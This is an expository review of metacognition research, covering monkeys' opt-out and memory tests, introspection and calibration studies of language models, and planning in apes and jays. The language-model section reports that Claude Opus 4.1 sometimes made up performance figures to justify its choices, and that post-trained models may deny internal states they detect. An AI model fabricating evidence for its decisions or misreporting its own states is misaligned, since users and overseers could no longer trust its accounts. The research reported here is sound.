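The model gives a different response to each of three ranges of density, and "decline" is just one of those responses. The calculation does not involve Murph's knowledge or confidence. A thermostat that leaves both the heating and the cooling off between 19 and 22 degrees works in much the same way.

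Researchers have often added a second criterion, that the animal should be more accurate when it chooses to take a trial than when it cannot decline. The threshold model also meets this criterion. At level 28, an animal that had to answer and used a single cut-off at the boundary would be right about 80% of the time. If it could decline, it would answer only when its impression fell outside the middle range, and about 95% of those answers would be right. In *Metacognition in animals*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti describe a model based on familiar learning principles that meets both criteria in most of these tasks.

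One can still interpret the cut-offs as metacognitive. Smith and colleagues compared a model in which the cut-offs are confidence criteria with an associative model. In the associative model, mistakes weaken the monkey's tendency to answer "sparse" or "dense" near the boundary, and the monkey declines whenever this tendency falls below a fixed level. Both models fitted Murph's 180 response proportions closely, with average errors of 0.014 for the metacognitive model and 0.019 for the associative one. But when Smith and colleagues fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, the two sets of predictions differed by only about 0.001 on average.

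This is expected, because both models predict that the monkey will decline trials within a band around the middle of the scale. Only the metacognitive model allows the band to be off-centre, which probably explains why it fits Murph's data slightly better, but that difference has nothing to do with metacognition. Declining near the boundary has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between these two explanations, however many trials the monkey completes.

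### Le Pelley's simulation

An animal that gets feedback after every trial could learn its cut-offs from reward and punishment. To prevent this, Couchman and colleagues gave monkeys the most difficult trials only with deferred feedback. The monkeys finished a block of trials before receiving any of its rewards or timeouts. They still declined the difficult trials, which Couchman and colleagues took to rule out associative explanations.

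Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, showed that a simple reinforcement learning model accounts for key findings from studies of metacognition in monkeys. The model stores a strength for each combination of stimulus and response, and adjusts these strengths gradually in response to rewards and penalties. It also reproduces several other results that researchers had thought were a problem for associative explanations.

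A simplified version shows how declining can become the best option without ever earning a reward. After each response, the learner updates that response's value for the density it saw:

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. Over many trials, the value settles around the average outcome. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a timeout is worth −2 and declining is worth 0. If the learner is right with probability p at some density, the value of answering there tends towards p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2. This is negative when p is below two thirds, so the learner comes to decline at those densities. It does this because it has a low value for answering "sparse" or "dense" when the screen looks a certain way, without ever representing p.

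With deferred feedback, the learner does not know which response earned which outcome. If it credits every response in a block of four with the block's average outcome, each response gets a quarter of its own outcome plus a quarter of each of the other three. When the trials are in random order, the amount from the other three is the same on average for every response, so it does not affect which response has the highest value.

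| Chance of a correct answer | Value of answering compared with declining, immediate feedback | The same, feedback after four trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.13 |

Deferring the feedback slows association but does not rule it out. It makes the differences a quarter as large without changing the sign of any of them. The learner needs roughly four times as many trials to learn equally reliably, which is not a serious obstacle for monkeys that complete thousands.

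A model that learns values for particular densities does not explain why a monkey would decline trials appropriately in a new task with unfamiliar stimuli, or when nothing on the screen indicates how hard the trial will be. One could add memory strength to the model as another stimulus, but then the monkey would be responding to its own memory, and the model would be much less clearly an alternative to metacognition.

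Capuchin monkeys rarely or never decline trials in density tests, as Eaton and colleagues note, although macaques do so readily. Six capuchins mostly ignored the option to decline, but they used a "middle" response for the same densities when it earned food. Le Pelley has replied that an associative model can produce infrequent declining if one of its parameters is set appropriately. This is true, but a different setting would have fit the opposite result, so the capuchins' behaviour is weak evidence for the model. It is also weak evidence against the model, because animals may differ in how much they dislike timeouts.

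### Declining before the test appears

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested memory instead of perception. Two monkeys each saw a picture and, after a delay, had to find it among several others. On two thirds of trials, they could decline the test after the delay, before the test pictures appeared. On the remaining trials they had to take it. A correct answer earned a preferred food, a mistake earned nothing, and declining earned a less preferred food.

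Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. When they had a choice, they made it before seeing the test pictures. This rules out two simpler explanations for declining a test: a learned aversion to difficult displays, and competition between pictures that attracted them equally.

Hampton's design does not remove every external cue. Some pictures may be easier to remember than others, and a monkey could learn which ones. Hampton therefore included occasional trials with no picture to remember, and the monkeys declined the memory test much more often on these trials. They were therefore probably not just avoiding particular pictures, although the missing picture was itself a cue they could notice.

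The monkeys also declined more often after longer delays. Eaton and colleagues raise the possibility that the monkeys used the length of the delay as a cue, since declining was the better choice after a long wait. But the monkeys remained accurate at long delays when they could choose which tests to take. If a monkey went only by the delay, the tests it took after a long wait would be no easier than the ones it declined, so its accuracy should be the same as on forced tests at that delay. The monkeys must have used something else that varied from trial to trial and predicted whether they would remember.

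The monkey could have based its decision to decline the test on the memory itself, or perhaps on how much attention it had paid to the picture. A monkey could learn to decline whenever it had been looking elsewhere when the picture appeared. Pigeons have not shown the same ability when they have to decide before the test, so the task apparently requires more than the discrimination learning that pigeons do well.

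Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness across multiple generalization tests*, changed a memory test to examine whether learned cues could explain when monkeys decline it. Monkeys that rely on a cue specific to one test should stop declining appropriately when the test no longer provides that cue. Six monkeys went through a series of such changes, and the results supported memory awareness across them. Learned cues could explain these results only if some cue remained useful throughout.

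*Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (*Learning & Memory*, 2025) compared the judgements that six male rhesus monkeys made about their memory before and during the test in two kinds of memory task. One task favoured working memory, which requires the animal to keep information active throughout the delay. The other favoured familiarity, the sense of having seen something before, which arises when the item appears again. The monkeys judged their memory accurately at both times in both tasks, and most accurately when they could see the test in the familiarity task.

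The advantage of seeing the test makes sense, because a familiar picture can prompt the monkey to take it. Accurate judgements before the familiarity test are harder to explain this way, because the monkeys could not yet see the picture. They may have kept some information active even though the task did not favour doing so, or judged from how well they had attended at the start. Hampton (2019) also distinguishes judgements made before the test from those made during it, and argues that some monkey metacognition appears to rely on introspection of private mental states. Decisions made before the test are better evidence for this than decisions made while looking at it, even though they are often less accurate.

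### Betting on answers and asking for hints

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) had two rhesus monkeys bet on answers they had already given. The monkeys first learned to do this in perceptual tasks and were then given a memory task. Each monkey saw six pictures one after another and then had to find one of them in a display of nine. After answering, it bet by choosing one of two icons. According to Eaton and colleagues, the high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The low-confidence icon always brought a small reward.

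The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after mistakes, and they did so immediately in the new task. They could not have used values learned for particular lines or shapes to bet on their memory of photographs. Transfer therefore rules out associations with specific stimuli as an explanation, including the kind in Le Pelley's simulation.

Testing whether monkeys transfer their betting from a perceptual task to a memory task does not remove cues from their own behaviour. An animal that doesn't know the answer may hesitate or look back and forth, as the dolphin did. Hesitation means much the same thing in both tasks, so a monkey that had learned to bet low after hesitating could transfer this rule without monitoring its memory. To test this, researchers could compare bets after correct and incorrect answers that took equally long. If the monkeys still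 bet higher on the correct ones, response time could not be the only cue.

Kornell and colleagues also let the monkeys ask for hints. The monkeys had to touch a set of pictures in a fixed order, and they could request a hint about which one came next, but then received a less attractive reward for completing the sequence. They asked for fewer hints as they learned a sequence, which a fixed attraction to the hint button would not explain. The decline is weaker evidence of memory monitoring, because new pictures are also unfamiliar, and an animal could learn to ask for hints whenever the pictures look new.

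Monkeys' errors in judging their own confidence may be more informative than their successes. Ferrigno and colleagues (2019) found that monkeys' confidence judgements depend partly on salient perceptual features of the stimuli, which causes errors similar to those found in people. People tend to be more confident about things that are easy to process, even when ease is unrelated to accuracy. If monkeys had direct and accurate access to the quality of their memories, these features should not affect their confidence. The errors suggest that monkeys infer their confidence from cues, as people often do.

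This makes human and monkey confidence look more alike, but it is only modest evidence against an associative explanation. A monkey could learn from experience that it is usually right about conspicuous stimuli, and so bet too much when it is wrong about one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a feature that makes a stimulus easier to process but has not predicted reward in the monkey's past.

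### Declining under a memory load

Smith, Coutinho and colleagues (2013) used the density task again in *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, which reports the experiment that provided Murph's results. In one version, four macaques could decline difficult trials. In another, they could use a "middle" response to identify densities near the middle of the range. The experimenters sometimes gave them a memory task at the same time.

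The memory task disrupted declining far more than it disrupted the sparse, middle or dense responses. Under the simple threshold model, "decline" is just a third category for stimuli of middling density, so it should be about as easy to use as "middle", and a memory load should affect the two equally. The result instead suggests that declining requires more working memory and attention than classifying the stimulus. This counts against the simpler explanation that declining is a well-practised reflex to middling stimuli, which the original density test could not exclude.

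The comparison isn't perfect, because a correct "middle" response earned food while declining only led to the next trial. A distracted monkey might stop declining first simply because that response was less attractive. Researchers could check this by making both responses equally valuable and testing whether the memory load still affected declining more. Even that result would not show that the monkeys were thinking about their own minds, since many decisions about the outside world also require working memory.

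### Seven explanations for looking again

Researchers also test whether animals look for information they lack. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several tubes. Chimpanzees and orangutans that saw the food being hidden chose a tube almost immediately, while those that did not see it looked into the tubes before choosing. Rhesus monkeys behave similarly. These tests require less training than opt-out tests, and Eaton and colleagues point out that they also give animals less opportunity to learn cues during testing.

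There are many other reasons to look into a tube, however. Basile and colleagues (2015) tested seven explanations with a computerised task in which rhesus monkeys could take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. One explanation was that the monkeys monitored their memory. The other six were:

- Rote response learning, in which the monkey has learned to look again under particular conditions.
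- Behavioural cue association, in which its own hesitation prompts it to look.
- Expectancy violation, in which it looks because something surprising has happened.
- Response competition, in which no answer attracts it strongly enough to stop it looking.
- A generalised search strategy, in which it looks around by habit until it finds what it wants.
- Postural mediation, in which it keeps its body turned towards the answer and looks again if it has lost this position.

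Basile and colleagues found no evidence for any of these six explanations. The monkeys asked to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether from natural variation or because the experimenters had weakened it. The experimental change is especially useful because a cue that merely tends to accompany forgetting need not change when memory is weakened. The study also found limited evidence that the monkeys relied on how easily a memory came to mind.

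This experiment covered many more explanations than most do, which makes its result stronger. But the list was not exhaustive, and a combination of two mechanisms might explain the results better than either alone. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), a review of these methods, concludes that none of the main designs entirely rules out non-metacognitive explanations, but it reports a consensus that low-level association cannot fully explain the results.

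*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024) later tested information seeking outside the laboratory, varying the effort of looking and the value of the reward. If monkeys look out of a learned habit, changing the effort should either have no effect or have the same effect whether or not they know where the food is. Nine monkeys showed the basic metacognitive pattern. Five of them tended to look less when looking took more effort and they already knew where the food was, but kept looking when they needed the information. The difference was statistically significant for three of the nine. If there were no real differences and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, three or more would be significant less than 1% of the time. So some of the monkeys probably weighed whether looking was worth the effort, though individuals varied a great deal.

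### Carruthers's objection

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that simple association does not explain the primate results, but he objects to concluding from this that monkeys represent their own mental states. *Two Concepts of Metacognition* distinguishes executive processes, which control attention and working memory, from metarepresentation, which is thinking about thoughts. Researchers call both "metacognition", but an animal could have executive processes without metarepresentation.

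In the density task, a monkey may be slightly more inclined to believe that the box is dense than that it is sparse. It can have this graded belief about the box without also having a belief such as "I am uncertain". Carruthers suggests that the monkey imagines pressing "dense" and pressing "sparse", expects from experience that each is unlikely to work, and feels bad about both actions. Declining then seems better than either, although the monkey has thought only about the box and the available actions.

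He gives a similar explanation for memory tests. A monkey can follow the rule "take the test if there was a red bird on the screen, and otherwise decline", where "a red bird" stands for whatever image the monkey recalls. If no image comes to mind, the monkey declines. It has used its memory, and perhaps searched it, but only to work out what had been on the screen. A person who followed the same rule might describe it as "I took the test if I could remember", which is a thought about memory, but the description could come after the decision.

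The memory-load result fits this explanation well. Imagining actions and keeping a picture in mind both use working memory, so another memory task should interfere with them. Transfer to new tasks also fits, because any difficult judgement can make the available actions seem unlikely to succeed. These experiments are therefore little evidence that monkeys think about their own thoughts, even though they are the best evidence against association.

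Advocates of animal metacognition can reply by making a more modest claim. Smith and colleagues say that uncertainty monitoring need not take the full, conscious form it has in humans. If metacognition means detecting and managing uncertainty, Carruthers's monkey has it, and part of the dispute is about what the word means. But this reply does not support using the results as evidence that monkeys are aware of their own minds.

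Smith and colleagues also argue that it would be unparsimonious to explain the behaviour of monkeys and people differently, because they have related brains and produce nearly identical results in some of these tasks. Carruthers can agree and still reject metarepresentation, because he thinks that people probably also decide in these tasks without it. People's reports show that they can think about their uncertainty, but not that such thoughts caused them to decline a trial.

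Brain research provides some evidence that behaviour in these tests does not. According to *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), a paper on the cultural origins of metacognition, inactivating parts of the prefrontal cortex in rodents and monkeys can change how well their confidence tracks their accuracy without changing the accuracy itself. So a separate process seems to evaluate the first judgement. But the same paper points out that this process may be automatic and learned through reinforcement. It could also be the process that evaluates actions in Carruthers's explanation, which would not need to represent a mental state.

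Carruthers proposes testing people with autism or schizophrenia who have difficulty thinking about mental states but have intact working memory. If declining a trial does not depend on thinking about mental states, they should still decline the trials they are likely to get wrong, but their reports of uncertainty should match their performance less well. If their ability to decline were also impaired, this would suggest that people use thoughts about their own uncertainty to decide, and the similarity between people and monkeys would be better evidence that monkeys do too.

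## Metacognition and introspection in language models

Language models, unlike monkeys, can say that they are unsure, but this is weak evidence that they monitor their own uncertainty. A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The people who wrote that text often said they were unsure, especially about obscure questions. A model that had learned to continue text as people do would therefore express doubt in roughly the right places, even if nothing inside it kept track of whether it was likely to be right.

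Models can also make up the evidence they cite for their confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The model sometimes justified its choice by comparing the teammate's score on 50 earlier questions with its own, which it gave as 22%, 64% and 36% in three different replies. Ackerman found that it sometimes made these figures up.

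### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Researchers can measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage or by using the probabilities it assigns to next tokens. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models of the time were well calibrated on true-or-false questions, and then had them estimate the probability that their own answers were correct.

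Good calibration doesn't require self-monitoring. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous people and 100 about obscure ones, and gets 95 right in the first group and 5 in the second. If it reports 95% confidence for every famous person and 5% for every obscure one, it is perfectly calibrated. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model scores 0.95 on it, where chance is 0.5. But anyone could have produced the same percentages by looking at the names in the questions. Among the obscure people, the AUROC is 0.5, so the model's confidence doesn't help identify its five correct answers.

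*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes this point with a similar example and recommends comparing a model's confidence in different answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. It found that even small differences in confidence between such answers reflected real differences in the chance of being correct. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) instead controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at questions that the same number of other models had solved. A confidence estimate based on the model's record of past attempts beat the model's stated confidence by 0.08 in AUROC overall and by 0.05 with difficulty held constant. The remaining advantage need not come from self-monitoring, because an outsider could read the same record.

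### Delegating and declining

Ackerman adapted the opt-out test from animal research and ignored what models say about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on 50 questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible. A simpler game, in which the model could pass or answer and risk losing a point, gave broadly similar results, but the choices depended more on how hard the question would seem to anyone.

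The 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, included Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The test used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Each model had previously answered the same questions without the option to delegate. A model that monitors its own knowledge should mostly delegate the questions it got wrong.

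A model that delegates whatever looks hard should show the same pattern. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, answer type, question length, the proportion of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

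The measure was the partial correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it in the game, which is the correlation that remains after removing what the controls can predict. Many models had a significant correlation, but the highest was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation left over by the controls. Few models had a significant correlation on all four sets of questions.

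This measure can underestimate self-monitoring, because a model may be confident and wrong. Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. With four options, the entropy is 2 bits if each has a probability of 25%, and about 0.24 bits if one has 97% and the others 1% each. The correlation between entropy and delegation was nearly 0.5 for the best model.

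The models' errors suggest that they also relied heavily on how questions looked. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team outperformed its better member working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

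A simpler explanation resembles the response competition that Basile and colleagues considered in monkeys. If "delegate" and the possible answers are all candidates for the next token, a model will tend to choose "delegate" when no answer is probable, even if it doesn't assess its confidence. Ackerman tested this by having some models decide whether to answer before they could give an answer. The correlations were smaller but generally remained. A model could still have learned during training which kinds of question it gets wrong, although this seems less likely for obscure facts.

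Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict what it would say. The experimenter tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. Several models changed their answers more often than when told only that their response had been lost. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of questions that did not fit guessing, choosing implausible options or adding random noise. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have, and they changed them more often when they had been unsure at first. By contrast, a person who could recall their first thought would find it easiest to avoid when they had been sure of it.

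In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a more conventional opt-out test on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. They measured each model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with a fifth option to decline. Earlier confidence predicted declining about ten times as strongly as the alternatives they tested, including the content of the question and how easy it was to find relevant information. Question difficulty alone did not explain this effect. They measured difficulty by asking GPT-4o each question 20 times with the options in different orders.

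They also changed Gemma's confidence directly by adding a pattern to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Gemma declined less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. However, they obtained the pattern by comparing questions where Gemma strongly favoured answering over declining with questions where it favoured answering only slightly. Adding the pattern may therefore have changed the tendency to decline directly, rather than through an assessment of confidence.

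### Predicting one's own behaviour

These tests depend on a list of external cues, which may be incomplete. An alternative is to compare the model with an outside observer that has the same external information. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning they can know their mental states in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching how you behave. If a model has such access, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has learned from the same record of that behaviour.

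In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) looked for this signature by asking models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts, for example whether their answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. The models had to reply without reasoning in writing. At first they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They also did the reverse, training GPT-4o on its own behaviour and Llama on GPT-4o's, and tested both models on kinds of prompt that were not in the training examples.

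| Model whose behaviour was to be predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

General ability does not explain the result, since each model had the advantage when predicting itself. A shortage of examples does not explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Llama's predictions also matched how often it gave its less likely answers, although its training examples contained only the most likely ones.

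In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behaviour changed, GPT-4o predicted the new behaviour correctly 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although none of the new training involved predictions. A model that had memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

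The advantage has limits. For GPT-3.5, it was only 0.8 percentage points. Models could not predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged (76.5% versus 74.5%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its answer may work out the answer internally and then read off the character, which would be much harder if the answer were a whole story. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would count as privileged access, but they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states. A person can find out how they would finish a sentence by silently finishing it, without thinking about how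 they choose words. Carruthers's objection to the monkey experiments is similar.

### When the other model is similar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise the separate objection that a model may predict itself better than another model does merely because the two models differ. If a model answers questions about its behaviour using general habits from its training, those habits also affect the behaviour itself, so its predictions will fit its own behaviour better than that of a model trained differently. Binder and colleagues tested pairs of models in both directions, which rules out a difference in ability as an explanation but not this effect.

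Song and colleagues tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, without fine-tuning them. They measured which of two sentences each model assigned the higher probability, and separately asked it which was the better English sentence. They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some models were near copies of each other, differing only in the random numbers used at the start of training. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near copy's probabilities.

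They did not find this for grammar or, in a second experiment, for next-word prediction. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25. The correlation was only about 0.03 lower when the answers were compared with the probabilities of unrelated models, and not significantly lower when they were compared with those of near copies.

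Near copies are a fairer comparison, but they also leave less to find. If two models have the same preference on 95% of questions, even one with perfect access to its own preferences can match itself only 5 percentage points better than it matches the other. Controlling for similarity statistically, as Song and colleagues also did, creates another problem. Suppose that model A's answers are its own preferences plus random error, and that they have a correlation of r with those preferences. If A's preferences have a correlation of s with model B's, then

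correlation of A's answers with B's preferences = r × s

With r = 0.2, A's answers correlate at 0.2 with its own preferences, 0.18 with those of a near copy (s = 0.9) and 0.1 with those of a less similar model (s = 0.5). These points lie on a straight line, so a regression that controls for similarity finds no additional effect of being the same model, even though A's answers come directly from its own preferences. The unadjusted correlations are better evidence for Song and colleagues' conclusion, because a model's answers matched the preferences of unrelated models almost as well as its own.

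Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and asked about different things, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Other results also vary by task. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models did no better than other models that read the same text. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This could be because Qwen knew more of the answers, but neither model showed a self-knowledge advantage when the answers were hidden from both.

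A model can sometimes answer questions about its internal states using only information in the input. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict labels that the experimenters had computed from its activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did just as well. When Singh's team changed the labels to no longer correspond to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

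### Planting a thought

In most of these experiments, researchers have to infer the internal state that the model is supposed to report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted a known state instead. To get a pattern for the word "bread", for example, one records a model's activations when it is asked about bread and subtracts its average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added such a pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

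When experimenters know a language model's internal state, they can check the model's report against it. If a monkey bets high on a wrong answer, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether its memory was misleading or it misjudged a poor memory. With a language model, the experimenter can also add or remove the state without changing the prompt, so the model cannot infer the correct report from the prompt.

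A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had detected something before it named the right concept, because a model that had already written about bread could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a correct report was at least six or seven times as probable with an injection as without one. This is good evidence that the injection caused the reports, but it does not distinguish introspection from other ways of detecting an injection.

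To test whether an injection makes the model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey added the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it would normally answer no. Affirmative answers did not increase. The model might also have claimed to detect an injection so that it could talk about the injected concept, such as bread. But when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

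### Replications and simpler detectors

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found detection in two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. It also compared versions of Gemma before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a third version, the experimenters removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Claims an injection when there is one | Claims an injection when there is none |
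|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version often claims that an injection has occurred but cannot detect injections. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Removing the refusal pattern increased detection, which suggests that post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect this learned denial.

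*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides more evidence of this. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B usually denied that anything had been injected, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. In the same study, giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work increased its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to about 40%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. However, a LessWrong post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a negative result on a much larger model.

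In small models, apparent detection of injected concepts may just be a tendency to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) injected concepts while asking questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injections pushed the model towards "yes" on these questions almost exactly as much as on the question about injected thoughts (correlation 0.999). Opus 4.1 passed a similar control, so this tendency does not explain Lindsey's result.

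A model might also detect that something is unusual without recognising that the disturbance is in its own activations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues, from experiments on a Qwen and a Llama model, that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 also had to name the concept, but a model could do this by detecting a disturbance and then naming the word that the injection had made most likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection and identification depend on largely different parts of the network.

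Singh and colleagues tested the anomaly explanation by adding a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but they injected nothing. A model that monitors its activations for interference should distinguish these trials from real injections, while one that responds to anything unusual should confuse the two. Four open models often mistook the prompts for injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. They could not test the Claude models this way, so Opus 4.1 might have done better.

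A model could pass this test without representing its own states. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be accurate and would depend directly on the internal state, but the rule would only detect that a threshold had been crossed. The mechanism in Gemma is more complicated than a single threshold. Some parts of the network respond to injections in many different directions and suppress other parts that normally produce the answer "no". It is unclear whether this amounts to representing an injected thought or is only a more sensitive form of detection.

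## Planning in apes and birds

Planning means choosing what to do now by evaluating its future consequences. Animals can prepare for the future without planning, as when a young squirrel buries nuts before its first winter. Researchers therefore commonly look for behaviour that meets three conditions: the animal acts for a need it does not currently feel, the situation is new to it, and the act has never earned it a reward. An animal that already feels the need may just be following its present desire. In a familiar situation it may be following a routine, and if the act has paid off before, it may be repeating what worked.

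The first condition comes from the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can set aside their current motivation to act for a future need. On this view, a well-fed animal may store food by instinct, but not because it expects to be hungry tomorrow. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, explain why researchers use the hypothesis as a test. Someone who imagines a future scene vividly enough to experience it in advance should feel some of the motives that go with it, and those motives can influence what they do now.

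An animal could plan without ever meeting this condition. A person who writes a shopping list while hungry, for example, is planning even though they already feel the need.

Many experiments use a version of the spoon test, which the psychologist Endel Tulving based on an Estonian tale. In the version given in *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, a girl dreams that she cannot eat her pudding because she has no spoon, so she puts a spoon under her pillow in case she has a similar dream. An animal passes if it takes a tool from one place and keeps it for a problem it will face later in another place.

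### Apes that saved tools

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans would save tools they needed later. They trained five of each species to use a tool to get grapes from an apparatus, then let them take tools away and bring them back an hour later. The apes selected, carried and saved suitable tools more often than the baseline. A second experiment extended the delay to 14 hours, and a third showed that the apes could succeed without seeing the apparatus when they chose a tool.

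Mulcahy and Call checked whether the apes were carrying tools out of habit by showing four apes the grapes and then taking the grapes away. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of the apes never brought the tool back and the other two seldom did. The apes were therefore not carrying tools just because they enjoyed it. However, an ape that has learned to value a tool because it produces grapes might also lose interest in it when the grapes disappear.

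The main experiments do not test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the apes presumably wanted grapes both when they chose the tools and when they used them. The apes had also learned in training that these tools produced grapes. The later dispute about ravens centres on the same problem.

### Scrub-jays and tomorrow's breakfast

Jays hide food and come back for it later. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues used this habit to test whether California scrub-jays provide for a future lack of food. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On six consecutive days, each jay spent the first two hours in one of two compartments. One always had food at that time and the other never did, and for the rest of the day the jay could eat freely. On the sixth evening, the jays could store food in both compartments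 for the first time, and they stored more in the one that had no food in the mornings. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food in the morning, and the jays preferred to store in each compartment the food it had lacked.

The jays had not stored or recovered food in the experiment before the test, so they could not have been repeating a choice that had worked. They had also been able to eat for most of the day, so they were probably not very hungry. But the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth has suggested a simpler mechanism called compensatory caching, in which jays may tend to store a food wherever they have not found it before. Spreading food out protects it from thieves, and a bird could inherit this tendency without expecting anything about the next morning.

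Other experiments tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly by feeding jays one food until they lost their appetite for it. The jays still stored that food if it was the one they would lack later. However, they stored and recovered food several times in these experiments, so they could have learned which choices had better results. Amodio and colleagues note that compensatory caching and learning from recovery can together explain all of these results, although neither can alone.

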